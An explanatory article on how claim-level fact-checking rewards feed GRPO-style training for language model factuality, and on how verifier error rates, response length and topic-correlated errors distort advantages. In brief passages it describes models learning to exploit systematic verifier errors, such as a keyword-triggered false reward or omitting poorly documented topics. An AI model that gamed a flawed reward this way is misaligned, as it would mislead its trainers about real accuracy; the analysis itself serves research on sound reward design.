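# How response length and correlated verifier errors bias factuality advantage estimates

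## How does checking a response claim by claim produce a training signal?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often state false things in fluent prose. One way to make them more accurate is to train them with an automatic fact-checker. The model writes an answer, the fact-checker checks its statements, and the training program makes answers that pass more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from a numerical reward for its own output rather than from examples written by others. When the answer is a single number, as in a mathematics exercise, the check takes one comparison. But a biography may contain forty statements, some true and some false, so the fact-checker first has to split the text into individual statements.

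The fact-checker makes mistakes of its own, and the training program cannot tell an earned reward from a mistaken one. What those mistakes do to the model depends on the route from one checked statement to one update. For a single prompt the route has seven steps:

1. The model writes several responses to the prompt. These G responses form a group.
2. A language model extracts the claims from each response. A claim is a single statement that one can check on its own, and T is the number of claims in the response.
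3. The verifier, the automatic system that does the checking, searches for evidence on each claim.
4. The verifier gives a verdict on each claim: 1 if it accepts the claim, 0 if it rejects it. S is the number of claims it accepts.
5. The training program combines the verdicts into one reward for the whole response, most simply the share accepted, S/T.
6. The training program subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The difference is the response's advantage.
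7. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so.

### From text to verdicts

Steps 2 to 5 were first used to measure models, not to train them. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) split machine-written biographies into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reported the percentage that Wikipedia supports. It used such small units because whole sentences are often only partly right. In its ChatGPT biographies, 40% of sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Biographies averaged between 26 and 41 facts, depending on the model. SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Search for evidence and adds steps to clear up vague references and drop claims not worth checking. Both methods also try to check opinions and figures of speech,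 so *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could settle.

*Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model. In the original version, a language model extracts claims from the response one sentence at a time, using the neighbouring sentences to replace words like "he" with a name. VeriScore then enters each claim verbatim as a Google query. The verifier reads the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results and accepts the claim only if they support every part of it. For example, the results must support the founder, the year and the place in "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California".

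A rejected claim may therefore be one that the evidence contradicts or one that the search results don't settle. In Song and colleagues' study, people compared 320 claims with the search results and labeled 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive cases into a single "unsupported" verdict. Nearly all the unsupported claims in that sample were inconclusive, and some of those were probably true.

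Checking every claim is slow. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that an average response, with 14 sentences and 23 claims, takes 14 calls to the extraction model, 23 searches and 23 calls to the verification model, or about 100 seconds in total. That is tolerable for grading a finished model but close to useless inside a training loop, which needs a fresh score for every response the model writes. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut the time from two minutes per response to under five seconds, mostly by sending the requests in parallel. They then ran the whole loop during training with four responses per prompt. Their factuality reward is almost S/T, with one added to the denominator to avoid division by zero, and they tested it with and without extra terms for detail and relevance. The choice of formula also affects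 length, but the plain share S/T is enough to show how the signal arises.

### How verifier errors enter the score

A verifier can err in two directions. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a false claim, and its false-negative rate (FNR) is the probability that it rejects a true one. Let p stand for the response's true precision, the share of its claims that are in fact true. Now pick one of those claims at random. With probability p the claim is true, and the verifier accepts it with probability 1 − FNR. With probability 1 − p the claim is false, and the verifier accepts it with probability FPR. Adding the two routes to acceptance gives

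expected share accepted = p × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR

and collecting the terms that contain p gives

expected share accepted = FPR + J × p, where J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

J, the Youden index, measures how strongly the expected verdict follows the truth. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the same equation for a verifier that issues one verdict on a whole answer. The version for claims averages that equation over the claims of a response. It assumes that the two error rates are the same for every claim, which is probably false for real topics.

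Suppose a verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, so that J is 0.70. Under the equation, a response whose claims are all true scores 0.80 on average, and one whose claims are all false scores 0.10. Two responses with true precision 0.9 and 0.7 have expected scores of 0.73 and 0.59. The more precise response still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.14, which is J times the true gap.

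At J = 1 the verifier makes no errors. At J = 0 it accepts true and false claims equally often, so its verdicts carry no information, and below zero it accepts false claims more often than true ones. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested the boundary at J = 0 by training the small model Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming tasks with deliberately corrupted rewards. Accuracy rose during training when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The reward was one pass-or-fail verdict per program rather than a share of accepted claims, so the experiment supports the role of J in general more than any particular number for factuality training.

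Measuring the two rates for a real verifier is difficult because audits usually report something else. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes an audit of 300 claims in which human annotators confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. These figures are the shares of each verdict that were correct, whereas FPR is the share of false claims that the verifier accepts and FNR is the share of true claims that it rejects. Calculating FPR and FNR from the audit also requires the overall share of claims that the verifier accepts, which varies. In two collections of responses that Rajendhran and colleagues used, VeriScore accepted 68% and 59% of claims. If the audit's percentages held in both collections (an assumption made only for the arithmetic), FPR would be about 9% and FNR about 15% in the first, and about 6% and 20% in the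 second.

The annotators judged each claim only by the retrieved evidence and ignored their own knowledge. If the search missed the one page that proves a claim, the annotator would agree with the verifier that the claim is unsupported, and the verdict would count as correct. So even the converted figures measure only how accurately the verifier judges claims against the retrieved evidence, and not how often that evidence is incomplete.

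### From scores to advantages

A score of 0.70 tells the training program very little by itself. On an easy prompt it may be poor work, and on an obscure one it may be the best the model can do. The usual remedy is to compare the score with what one would expect for that prompt, and an older algorithm, PPO, trains a second model of similar size to supply the expectation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expectation. The *DeepSeekMath* team drew 64 responses per question. In GRPO,

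advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures the spread of the rewards within the group. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it as the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. (Some software instead divides the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of responses, which makes every advantage somewhat smaller in a small group.) The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the advantage as the value of a response relative to others from the same prompt. A response's advantage can therefore change when the other responses get better or worse, even if its own text stays the same.

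*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant called Dr. GRPO. It drops the division by the standard deviation, as well as a separate division by response length later in the calculation, on the ground that both distort the update. What remains is

advantage = reward − group mean,

and this is the form that Chen and colleagues used for factuality.

The last step uses the advantages to update the model. For each response, the training program computes the gradient of the log-probability, which is a direction in which a small change to the model's parameters makes that response more probable. In Rad and colleagues' simplified form, the program multiplies each response's gradient by its advantage, averages the results over the group and takes a small step in the resulting direction. A positive advantage pushes the model towards producing the response, and a negative one pushes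 it away. Real implementations also limit the size of the step.

The program gives the same advantage to every token of a response (tokens are the word fragments a language model writes in), so the update doesn't retain the verifier's separate judgments of each claim. A false sentence in a high-scoring response becomes more probable along with the true ones, and a true sentence in a low-scoring response becomes less probable. The model can still learn which kinds of claim pass, but only indirectly and over many groups, because those claims appear more often in responses that score higher than others in their group.

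### A group of four responses

In this invented example, four responses to one prompt contain 8, 12, 20 and 40 claims, and each response's reward is the share of its claims that the verifier accepts.

| Response | Accepted claims | Score | Dr. GRPO advantage | GRPO advantage | Effect of one verdict on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | +0.125 | +1.62 | 0.125 |
| B | 9 of 12 | 0.750 | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |
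| C | 14 of 20 | 0.700 | −0.050 | −0.65 | 0.050 |
| D | 27 of 40 | 0.675 | −0.075 | −0.97 | 0.025 |

The scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.077. Dividing the fourth column by the standard deviation gives the fifth. The update makes response A more probable, leaves B's probability unchanged, and makes C and D less probable. D contains 27 accepted claims, almost four times as many as A, and the update makes the model less likely to produce all of them.

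The last column, 1/T, is how much the score changes when the verdict on one claim flips. That is 0.125 for response A but only 0.025 for response D, a large difference given how close together the scores are. Had the verifier rejected one more claim in A, the score would have been 6 of 8, or 0.75, and A would have tied with B. D would have needed three more accepted claims to reach 0.75.

Any such change also affects the other responses' advantages through the group mean. With A at 0.75, the mean drops to about 0.719. A's Dr. GRPO advantage falls from +0.125 to +0.031, and each of the other three responses gains 0.031. Response B, whose advantage had been zero, would now become more probable because of one verdict on a claim that B does not contain.

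### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

A's lead over D could be undeserved for two different reasons. The verifier may have accepted a false claim in A because the search happened to return a misleading page. This error is due to chance, and on the next prompt a lucky verdict may go to a long response, or an unlucky one to a short response. Alternatively, A may have kept to the famous parts of its subject while D covered local history, and the verifier rejected several of D's true claims because the web has little information about that history. This error will recur on the next prompt that involves local history.

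Within this one group, the two cases can produce the same verdicts and therefore the same advantages, +1.62 for A and −0.97 for D. Over thousands of groups, their effects differ. Chance errors are noise that pushes the model in varying directions, so much of their effect cancels, though they slow learning. The local-history errors push the model in the same direction each time, and this bias can teach it to leave local history out.

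Gupta and Joshi distinguish random from systematic errors in similar terms, following a controlled study by Egashira and colleagues. An error is random if it depends on the prompt and response only through whether the answer is correct. It is systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword or a format, which the model can then learn to produce or avoid. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's survey, flipping the rewards of 40% of the questions (a J of only 0.2) still let Qwen2.5-7B climb from about 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% with correct rewards. The survey also describes a result from Egashira and colleagues, in which a verifier that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python" brought accuracy down to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under clean training. Random errors can also do serious damage, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed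 when only 30% of the questions had flipped rewards. The flipped-reward and "python" experiments both used one verdict per answer, whereas a claim-checking reward averages over many, so random errors can cancel within a single response before it is compared with the group.

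## When does checking more claims make a response's score more reliable?

The true precision p of a finished response is fixed, so any error in its score comes from the verifier. If the verifier errs independently on each claim, its errors are more likely to offset one another across forty claims than across ten. Checking more claims helps much less if a single cause makes many verdicts wrong at once.

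### Independent errors

A verdict that equals 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise has a variance of q × (1 − q), where variance means the average squared distance from the expected value. For a true claim q is 1 − FNR, so the variance is FNR × (1 − FNR). For a false claim q is FPR, and the variance is FPR × (1 − FPR). Weighting the two by their shares of the response gives the average variance per claim:

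s² = p × FNR × (1 − FNR) + (1 − p) × FPR × (1 − FPR).

Variances of independent errors add up, so the sum of the T verdicts has variance T × s². Dividing the sum by T divides its variance by T², and

variance of the score = s²/T.

The square root of this is the standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error. It halves when the number of claims quadruples.

Suppose the verifier from the previous section, with a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, checks a response with a true precision of 0.8. Then s² = 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.146. The expected score is 0.66 at any length. With independent errors, the score's standard deviation is 0.121 for ten claims and 0.060 for forty.

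The usual formula for the variance of a proportion would give 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224 per claim instead of 0.146. The 0.146 comes from verifier error, and the extra 0.078 comes from differences between the true and false claims the model happened to write. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of benchmark scores in the same way, into variance from the choice of questions and variance in the answers to a given question.

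The formula treats each verdict as random. Verdicts can vary between runs, because search results change and a language model may judge the same claim differently the second time. But a verifier can also be nearly deterministic, giving nearly the same verdicts on every run. FPR and FNR then describe how often it errs across claims of a certain kind.

### Correlated errors

When errors are not independent, the variance of the sum has an extra term for every pair of claims. This term is the covariance, which is positive when two errors tend to go in the same direction. Let rho be the average covariance divided by s². (If every claim had the same variance, this would be exactly the average correlation between errors.) Counting each pair in both orders, there are T × (T − 1) pairs, so the sum has variance T × s² + T × (T − 1) × rho × s². Dividing by T² gives

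variance of the score = (s²/T) × (1 + (T − 1) × rho),

which one can also write as

variance of the score = rho × s² + (1 − rho) × s²/T.

In the second form, T divides only the last term. As a response grows, the variance approaches rho × s² and not zero.

The factor 1 + (T − 1) × rho comes from survey sampling. Interviewing twenty households in one village is cheaper than interviewing twenty scattered ones, but neighbours resemble one another, so each extra interview adds less information. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, trace the term "design effect" to Leslie Kish's 1965 work. The design effect is an estimate's variance under the actual sampling plan divided by its variance under a simple random sample of the same size. For clusters of equal size, they give the same factor, with the number of households per cluster in place of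 T. They put rho near zero for age and sex and at 0.03 to 0.05 for some other variables. It can be high for access to a clinic, since either everyone in a village has access or no one does.

Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size. For a response, this is the effective number of claims, meaning the number of independently checked claims that would give the same variance. The table continues the worked example with rho = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

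| Claims | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, rho = 0.1 | Effective number of claims, rho = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.121 | 0.167 | 5.3 |
| 20 | 0.085 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| 40 | 0.060 | 0.134 | 8.2 |
| 100 | 0.038 | 0.126 | 9.2 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.121 | 10 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/rho, which is 10 here, so a response's score can't be more reliable than one based on ten independently checked claims, however long the response is. Much smaller correlations matter too, because a long response has many pairs of claims. At rho = 0.03, checking forty claims is about as reliable as checking 18 independent ones.

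*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) solves the formula for the number of correlated observations needed to reach a given effective number. At rho = 0.1, it takes 9 claims to reach an effective number of 5, 36 to reach 8 and 81 to reach 9, but no number of claims is enough to reach 10.

Checking more claims does less to improve a ranking when the errors on those claims are correlated. The previous section compared two responses with true precision 0.9 and 0.7, whose expected scores differ by 0.14. Suppose the errors in the two scores are independent of each other and roughly normally distributed. If errors on individual claims are also independent, the less precise response would score higher about 21% of the time with ten claims each and 5% with forty. With rho = 0.1, the same increase in claims would only lower the rate from 28% to 23%.

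Miller compared standard errors (the standard deviations of average scores) on real benchmarks with and without an allowance for clustering. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for clustering made the standard error about three times as large. That implies a design effect of about nine, so the 9,622 questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error was only 1.10 times as large. Questions that share a passage are a fair analogy for claims that share a subject, but neither figure measures rho for a claim verifier.

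### Random errors and fixed bias

So far the calculation covers only how the score scatters around its expected value, 0.66. The true precision is 0.80, and no amount of averaging closes that gap. The full error has three components:

score − true precision = fixed bias + shared error + average claim-level error.

Claim-level error affects one verdict at a time, as when a search for a date of birth returns a page with a misprint. Shared error affects many claims in a response at once but varies between responses. For example, the search engine may rank pages about someone else with the same name first, causing the verifier to reject many true claims. Fixed bias recurs in every response of the same kind. The local-history errors in the previous section and the general shortfall of 0.14 in the worked example are both fixed biases.

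In that example, the expected squared distance between the score and the true precision is

0.14² + rho × s² + (1 − rho) × s²/T = 0.0196 + 0.0146 + 0.1314/T.

Going from ten claims to forty cuts the last term from 0.0131 to 0.0033. The square root of the whole expression, a typical distance from the truth, falls only from 0.218 to 0.194, and it can't go below 0.185. (The part of the bias that is the same for every response in a group drops out when the training program subtracts the group mean.)

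Real verifiers have biases of about this size. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five automatic evaluators that judge whether a document supports a claim. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4-turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points relative to the human figure, while two smaller evaluators overestimated it. All five had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on supported and on unsupported claims) of 68% to 72%, so this common measure did not show the direction of the bias. The direction also changed with the dataset.

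More claims can make a fixed bias worse if a response counts as supported only when every claim in it is. When Godbole and Jia applied this rule to the same summaries, GPT-4-turbo's worst bias grew to 29.8 points. If the score is instead the share S/T, a constant claim-level bias stays the same as the response gets longer.

### What each kind of extra checking can reduce

| Remedy | Claim-level error | Shared error | Fixed bias |
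|---|---|---|---|
| More claims in the response | Shrinks in proportion to 1/T | Stays | Stays |
| Same claims again, same verifier | Only the part that changes between runs | Only if its cause changes between runs | Stays |
| Same claims, different verifiers | Shrinks where their errors differ | Shrinks where their errors differ | Shrinks where their biases differ |
| More responses | Averages out across responses | Averages out across responses | Stays |

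The benefit of rechecking the same claims is easy to overestimate. Miller analyzes a similar case in which a model answers each benchmark question several times, answers are scored 0 or 1, and question difficulty is spread evenly. Two answers per question cut the variance of the benchmark score by a third, and four cut it by half. More answers can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. In the forty-claim example with rho = 0.1, even removing all the claim-level error would lower the standard deviation only from 0.134 to 0.121 if the shared error stayed the same on every run.

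Averaging over several answers seems to help more than averaging over repeated judgments of the same answer. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that variation between repeated answers usually exceeded variation from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers made the comparisons considerably more precise. By contrast, in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the variance between two runs of the same judge (a language model that grades responses) was only about one-thirteenth of the variance between judges. A factual verifier that runs a fresh search each time may vary more than a judge that rereads the same text.

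Changing the verifier can reduce errors that rechecking with the same verifier does not. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had nine judges score the answers of 42 systems three times each, on a scale from 0 to 5. Some of the error came from particular judges scoring particular systems too high or too low. Anand's formula divides this part of the variance by the number of judges but not by the number of test questions. On AlpacaEval 2, one judge needed 153 questions to match two judges with 30. On the other three benchmarks, one judge could not match two at any number of questions.

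Such a preference is a fixed bias when one uses a single judge, but it varies across a panel of judges, so averaging their scores reduces it. Whether an error counts as random or fixed therefore depends on what one can vary. This source of variance almost disappeared when Anand's judges compared two answers side by side instead of scoring each alone. At first, 99.8% of Anand's repeated judgments were stored copies of earlier ones, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

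The benefit of adding judges to a panel is also limited, however, because different models make many of the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. By the design-effect formula, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli measured the correlation between judges on the same item, so the result shows how little a panel may add but can't be used to estimate rho, the correlation between claims in one response.

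Splitting forty claims evenly across four responses gives a more reliable average score than checking forty claims in one response, if the shared error is independent between responses. In the worked example, the average over the four responses has a standard deviation of 0.083, compared with 0.134 for the single response. Each ten-claim score is still as noisy as before, at 0.167, but training can benefit because it adds up the effects of many responses.

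Scoring more responses with the same judge does not remove that judge's fixed bias. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated how much scores on the MT-Bench benchmark varied with the choice of judge and how much they varied between repeated responses from one model. The variance from the choice of judge was larger for all five models tested. For Qwen, it was 0.947, compared with 0.266 between responses. Collecting more responses while keeping one judge would average out only the smaller variance.

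### One topic or many

Using a single rho assumes that verifier errors are equally correlated for every pair of claims in a response. That is probably untrue of a biography that covers childhood, business and charity work. If the search engine returns results for the wrong company, the checks on all the claims about the subject's company will be affected, while the checks on claims about childhood may not be.

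In *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri (1999) assume that two observations have correlation rho if they come from the same cluster and are uncorrelated otherwise. This model fits the case here, with topics as the clusters. If each topic has m claims, the design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × rho, so it depends on the number of claims per topic, not the number in the whole response.

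Topics are rarely equal in size. When cluster sizes differ a lot, Kalton and colleagues replace m with a weighted average, the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the total number of observations. The next table shows both versions for forty claims, again with s² = 0.146 and a correlation of 0.1 within each topic.

| How the forty claims are spread | Design effect | Effective number of claims | Standard deviation |
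|---|---|---|---|
| One topic | 4.9 | 8.2 | 0.134 |
| One topic of 24, four topics of 4 | 2.5 | 16.0 | 0.096 |
| Four topics of 10 | 1.9 | 21.1 | 0.083 |
| Eight topics of 5 | 1.4 | 28.6 | 0.071 |

So two responses of the same length, checked by the same verifier, can differ by a factor of more than three in their effective number of claims. The average correlation over all pairs of claims is 0.1 in the one-topic response but only about 0.01 in the eight-topic one, where most pairs contain claims on different topics. Rho for a whole response therefore depends on both the verifier and how the response spreads its claims across topics.

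For the same reason, the effect of adding claims depends on whether they cover new topics. Ten claims on one topic give a standard deviation of 0.167. Adding thirty more on that topic lowers it to 0.134, while adding thirty on three new topics lowers it to 0.083. The variance levels off at rho × s² divided by the number of topics if a response only adds detail to the same topics, but it keeps falling towards zero if the response keeps adding new topics of the same size.

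That last result holds only if errors on different topics are uncorrelated. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of only 0.02, perhaps because the verifier has mistaken the biography's subject for someone else. In the eight-topic response, each claim has four partners on its own topic and 35 on other topics, so the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 + 35 × 0.02 = 2.1. The effective number of claims drops from 28.6 to 19, and adding topics can no longer bring the standard deviation below 0.054.

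Rho within a topic may also fall as a response makes more claims about it. Kalton and colleagues note that larger survey clusters often have a lower rho because they are more diverse. Twenty claims about a career may likewise cover several employers and decades. If so, using a rho measured on short passages would overstate the problem in long ones.

An average over many comparisons can also understate the effect of clustering on a particular one. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculated design effects for the difference in score between pairs of models, using a benchmark's subject categories as clusters. The median was 1.88, but one pair had a design effect of 31.5 because the gap between the two models came mainly from particular subjects. Accounting for this raised the number of questions needed to tell them apart from 432 to 13,621. A claim verifier with a low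 average rho could have the same problem when comparing two responses that differ mainly in the topics they cover.

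## Why do a verifier's mistakes cluster by topic and by response?

The last section assumed a correlation of 0.1. Real correlation arises when a single cause changes the verifier's error rate on many claims at once. In an invented example, a verifier normally rejects 20% of true claims, but in one biography out of twenty its searches return pages about a better-known person with the same name, and it rejects 90% of the true claims. Even if errors on different claims are independent within each kind of biography, they are correlated when the two kinds are pooled, because one wrong rejection makes it more likely that the search found the wrong person, and therefore that the verifier will reject the next true claim too.

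For responses whose claims are all true, the correlation is

rho = variance of the error rate between responses ÷ (mean error rate × (1 − mean error rate)).

The mean error rate is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.235, and the variance of the error rate between biographies is 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.70² = 0.023. Dividing by 0.235 × 0.765 = 0.180 gives a rho of 0.13. Even a rare cause matters if it spoils a whole response. If the mix-up happens in only one biography out of a hundred, rho is still 0.03, which more than halves the effective number of claims in a forty-claim response.

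None of the studies described below counts how often a verifier confuses two people. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* allowed for the possibility by instructing human annotators to treat evidence about someone else with the same name as neither supporting nor contradicting a claim.

### Missing and misleading pages

VeriScore runs a separate search for each claim, but claims about the same entity often depend on the same few pages. Suppose only one local newspaper article gives a small company's founder, founding year and first product. If the search engine does not return that article, the verifier will probably reject all three claims.

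Early fact-checkers already struggled with little-known subjects. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), ten annotators checked 661 claims from 94 ChatGPT responses, starting with five passages that an automatic Google search had collected for each claim. For 222 claims, a third of the total, these passages were not enough to decide whether the claim was true, and the annotators had to search by hand. Of these, 125 turned out to be true and concerned specialist knowledge, or facts little known outside a particular country, region or company. Another 76 were false, and 21 remained undecided.

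In the whole collection, 30 claims stayed undecided even after a manual search, including expert-level claims about genes and black holes and private details such as a company's revenue. These claims came from 19 responses. If they were scattered at random over 94 responses of equal length, they would fall in about 26 of them, so the undecided claims seem to have bunched together somewhat. This is a rough calculation from the published totals, which Wang and colleagues did not make. Some of the bunching may only reflect differences in length, since a long response has more claims that could go undecided. The sample is also unusual, because the team picked responses that were likely to contain errors.

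The archive a fact-checker searches may lack the pages it needs. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traced the evidence for 293 claims through a fact-checker built on a model with 9 billion parameters. A hundred of the claims came from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real-world claims that human annotators had checked against web pages. Each of these had its own archive of web documents to search. The annotators had cited at least one page for 99 of them, but only 39 of those 99 claims had archives containing every cited page, and 33 had archives containing none. Better searching or judging cannot recover a missing page, although another page may sometimes provide the same evidence.

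A verifier can also make mistakes when it finds pages about the right subject. The study included 65 claims that annotators judged Wikipedia neither supports nor refutes. When the fact-checker searched a small collection of passages, which had nothing on the subject of 39 of these claims, it correctly abstained on 49 of the 65. When it searched all of Wikipedia, it found pages on the subjects and correctly abstained on only 14. Of its 51 errors, 48 were confident verdicts. Errors may therefore cluster around well-documented subjects as well as obscure ones. Obscure subjects lead to wrong rejections, while well-documented ones may have enough related text for the verifier to accept a claim that the text does not establish.

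The way a verifier searches can let one bad page affect its verdicts across a whole response. To save time, VeriFastScore searches once per sentence and pools the results, and one model judges every claim against that pool. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the pool for an average response contains about 186 snippets. A misleading snippet can therefore affect the verdict on any claim in the response, whereas in VeriScore it can affect only the claims whose own searches return it. The study does not measure whether pooling the evidence makes errors more correlated.

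### Changing the source of evidence

The choice of source can greatly change a verifier's verdicts. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* checked the same biographies twice with the same model, first using web search and then using only the subject's own article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia. For training methods that produced long biographies, precision (the share of claims accepted) was about twenty percentage points lower with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that the web supported, while the web supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did.

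Switching from web to Wikipedia evidence also changed the ranking of the methods. The models trained with FLAME and FactGRPO, two of the five methods compared, had slightly lower precision than the untrained model with web evidence but higher precision with Wikipedia evidence. The latter difference was statistically significant for FactGRPO. If the switch had lowered every response's precision by the same number of points, the ranking would have stayed the same, so the loss must have depended on which claims a model wrote or how it phrased them.

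Gaps in Wikipedia explain only part of the fall. The program searched each article by matching words in 25-word windows, so it could miss a relevant passage. Human annotators who read the Wikipedia passages confirmed 76% of the "supported" verdicts and 78% of the "unsupported" ones. The Wikipedia check's "supported" verdicts were therefore less reliable than those of the web-based check.

The Factcheck-Bench results separate the two error rates more directly, though the models are now old. Wang and colleagues ran the same verifiers with Wikipedia and with web pages and compared the verdicts with annotators' labels. A verifier based on GPT-3.5-Turbo had a false-negative rate of 33% with Wikipedia and 26% with the web. Its false-positive rate barely differed, at 40% and 38%. (These rates are one minus the published recall for true and for false claims.) A second verifier showed the same pattern.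 Using Wikipedia instead of the web mainly made the verifiers reject more true claims, as one would expect if Wikipedia lacked some of the relevant pages.

### Mistakes in extracting claims

One misreading during claim extraction can damage several neighbouring claims. In an example from Rajendhran and colleagues, a passage about James Joyce's short story "Araby" described a chimney and a riverbank as metaphors. VeriScore extracted the claims "The chimney symbolizes an unreachable goal" and "The riverbank symbolizes the protagonist's current position". Neither names the story, so a search for either is unlikely to find the right text. VeriFastScore, which processes the whole response at once, kept the title in both claims. It still rejected them, so the example shows lost context but not a changed verdict.

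In another example, VeriScore and VeriFastScore worded a claim differently and also reached different verdicts. The response stated that unpredictable weather in a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted "Navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms" and rejected it. VeriFastScore kept the weather as the cause and accepted the claim.

Lists and repetitions produce errors in the other direction. In a biography of the singer Mindy Smith, VeriScore extracted bare song titles from a list of singles and marked them as supported, although a title alone is not a claim. In another biography, it extracted both "Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader" and the same sentence with "an" in place of "a", and counted each as a supported claim. Two copies of a claim nearly always get the same verdict, so their errors have a correlation close to 1, and the second copy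 adds to T without adding any information. These examples come from *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, which also found that two runs of VeriScore on the same response extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time.

An extractor can also miss claims. Rajendhran and colleagues reviewed 401 claims from 21 responses by hand and found that VeriFastScore had missed claims in 29% of the responses. A missed claim is counted in neither S nor T. If the extractor missed claims at random, S/T would be noisier but about the same on average. But if it skips a whole paragraph that contains most of the response's false claims, S/T will be too high.

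In the most extreme case, the same team gave GPT-4o three worked examples and asked it to extract and check all claims in one step. It returned no claims for about 29% of the responses, and each such failure removed every claim in a response.

### Claims that rest on one another

Even perfect extraction leaves claims that depend on the surrounding text. Wang and colleagues discuss a text about Canada that contains the sentence "Queen Elizabeth II is also the queen of 15 other Commonwealth realms". The word "other" makes sense only if the reader knows that Canada is one of her realms. To stand alone, the claim must change to either 16 realms including Canada or 15 realms other than Canada. If an extractor just drops "other", the true statement becomes false.

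Adding the missing context creates a different problem, because VeriScore accepts a claim only if the search results support every part of it. Suppose a biography says that a woman directed the city museum and that, as its director, she doubled the number of visitors and bought a famous painting. Once an extractor has made these three claims self-contained, each mentions that she was the director. If the search results don't confirm her job, the verifier should reject all three, even if a newspaper reports the increase in visitors and the purchase of the painting.

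Correlation between the verifier's errors is different from correlation between the truths of the claims. If the woman never worked at the museum, all three claims are false, and a verifier that rejects all three has made no error. The response has low true precision, but that doesn't affect rho, which increases only when the verifier is wrong about several of the claims together.

### One verifier with the same gaps in every check

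A verifier applies the same model, instructions and rules to every claim, so a weakness in any of them affects all claims of a certain kind. The fact-checker that Pavlíček and colleagues studied had a rule for reported speech. If a claim contained a word such as "said", "announced" or "declared", a second call to the model checked whether the evidence showed who had said what and when. The rule was also triggered by the claim "35% of revenue goes to states", because it treated the noun "states" as a verb. In the main test, the rule reviewed 15 claims and replaced ten verdicts, seven of them correct, with "not enough information".

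A response about public finances could contain the word "states" in every second claim, while a response about a novelist might not contain it. A rule that depends on this word therefore makes errors depend on the topic, even though nobody wrote it with a topic in mind.

Other gaps come from the model's standard of proof. One claim called the film *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, while the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators considered the claim refuted, but the model abstained because the passage did not rule out horror. For four real-world claims, the evidence showed that the story had started on a satirical or fabricated news site, but the model judged this uninformative about the event itself. For four others, it did not take a further step, such as dividing two given numbers to check a percentage. Pavlíček and colleagues present these categories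 as exploratory because an AI system proposed them, and they note that the model's stricter standard may be defensible. But a verifier with this standard would probably reject many true claims in a response full of percentages, whatever the search returned.

### How often VeriScore errs

The human audit mentioned earlier gives some idea of VeriScore's overall error rates. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, two authors labeled the 300 claims independently, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 203 claims, 78% of those both had labeled. VeriScore matched their shared label on 84% of these 203 claims, including 97% of the ones it accepted and 65% of the ones it rejected.

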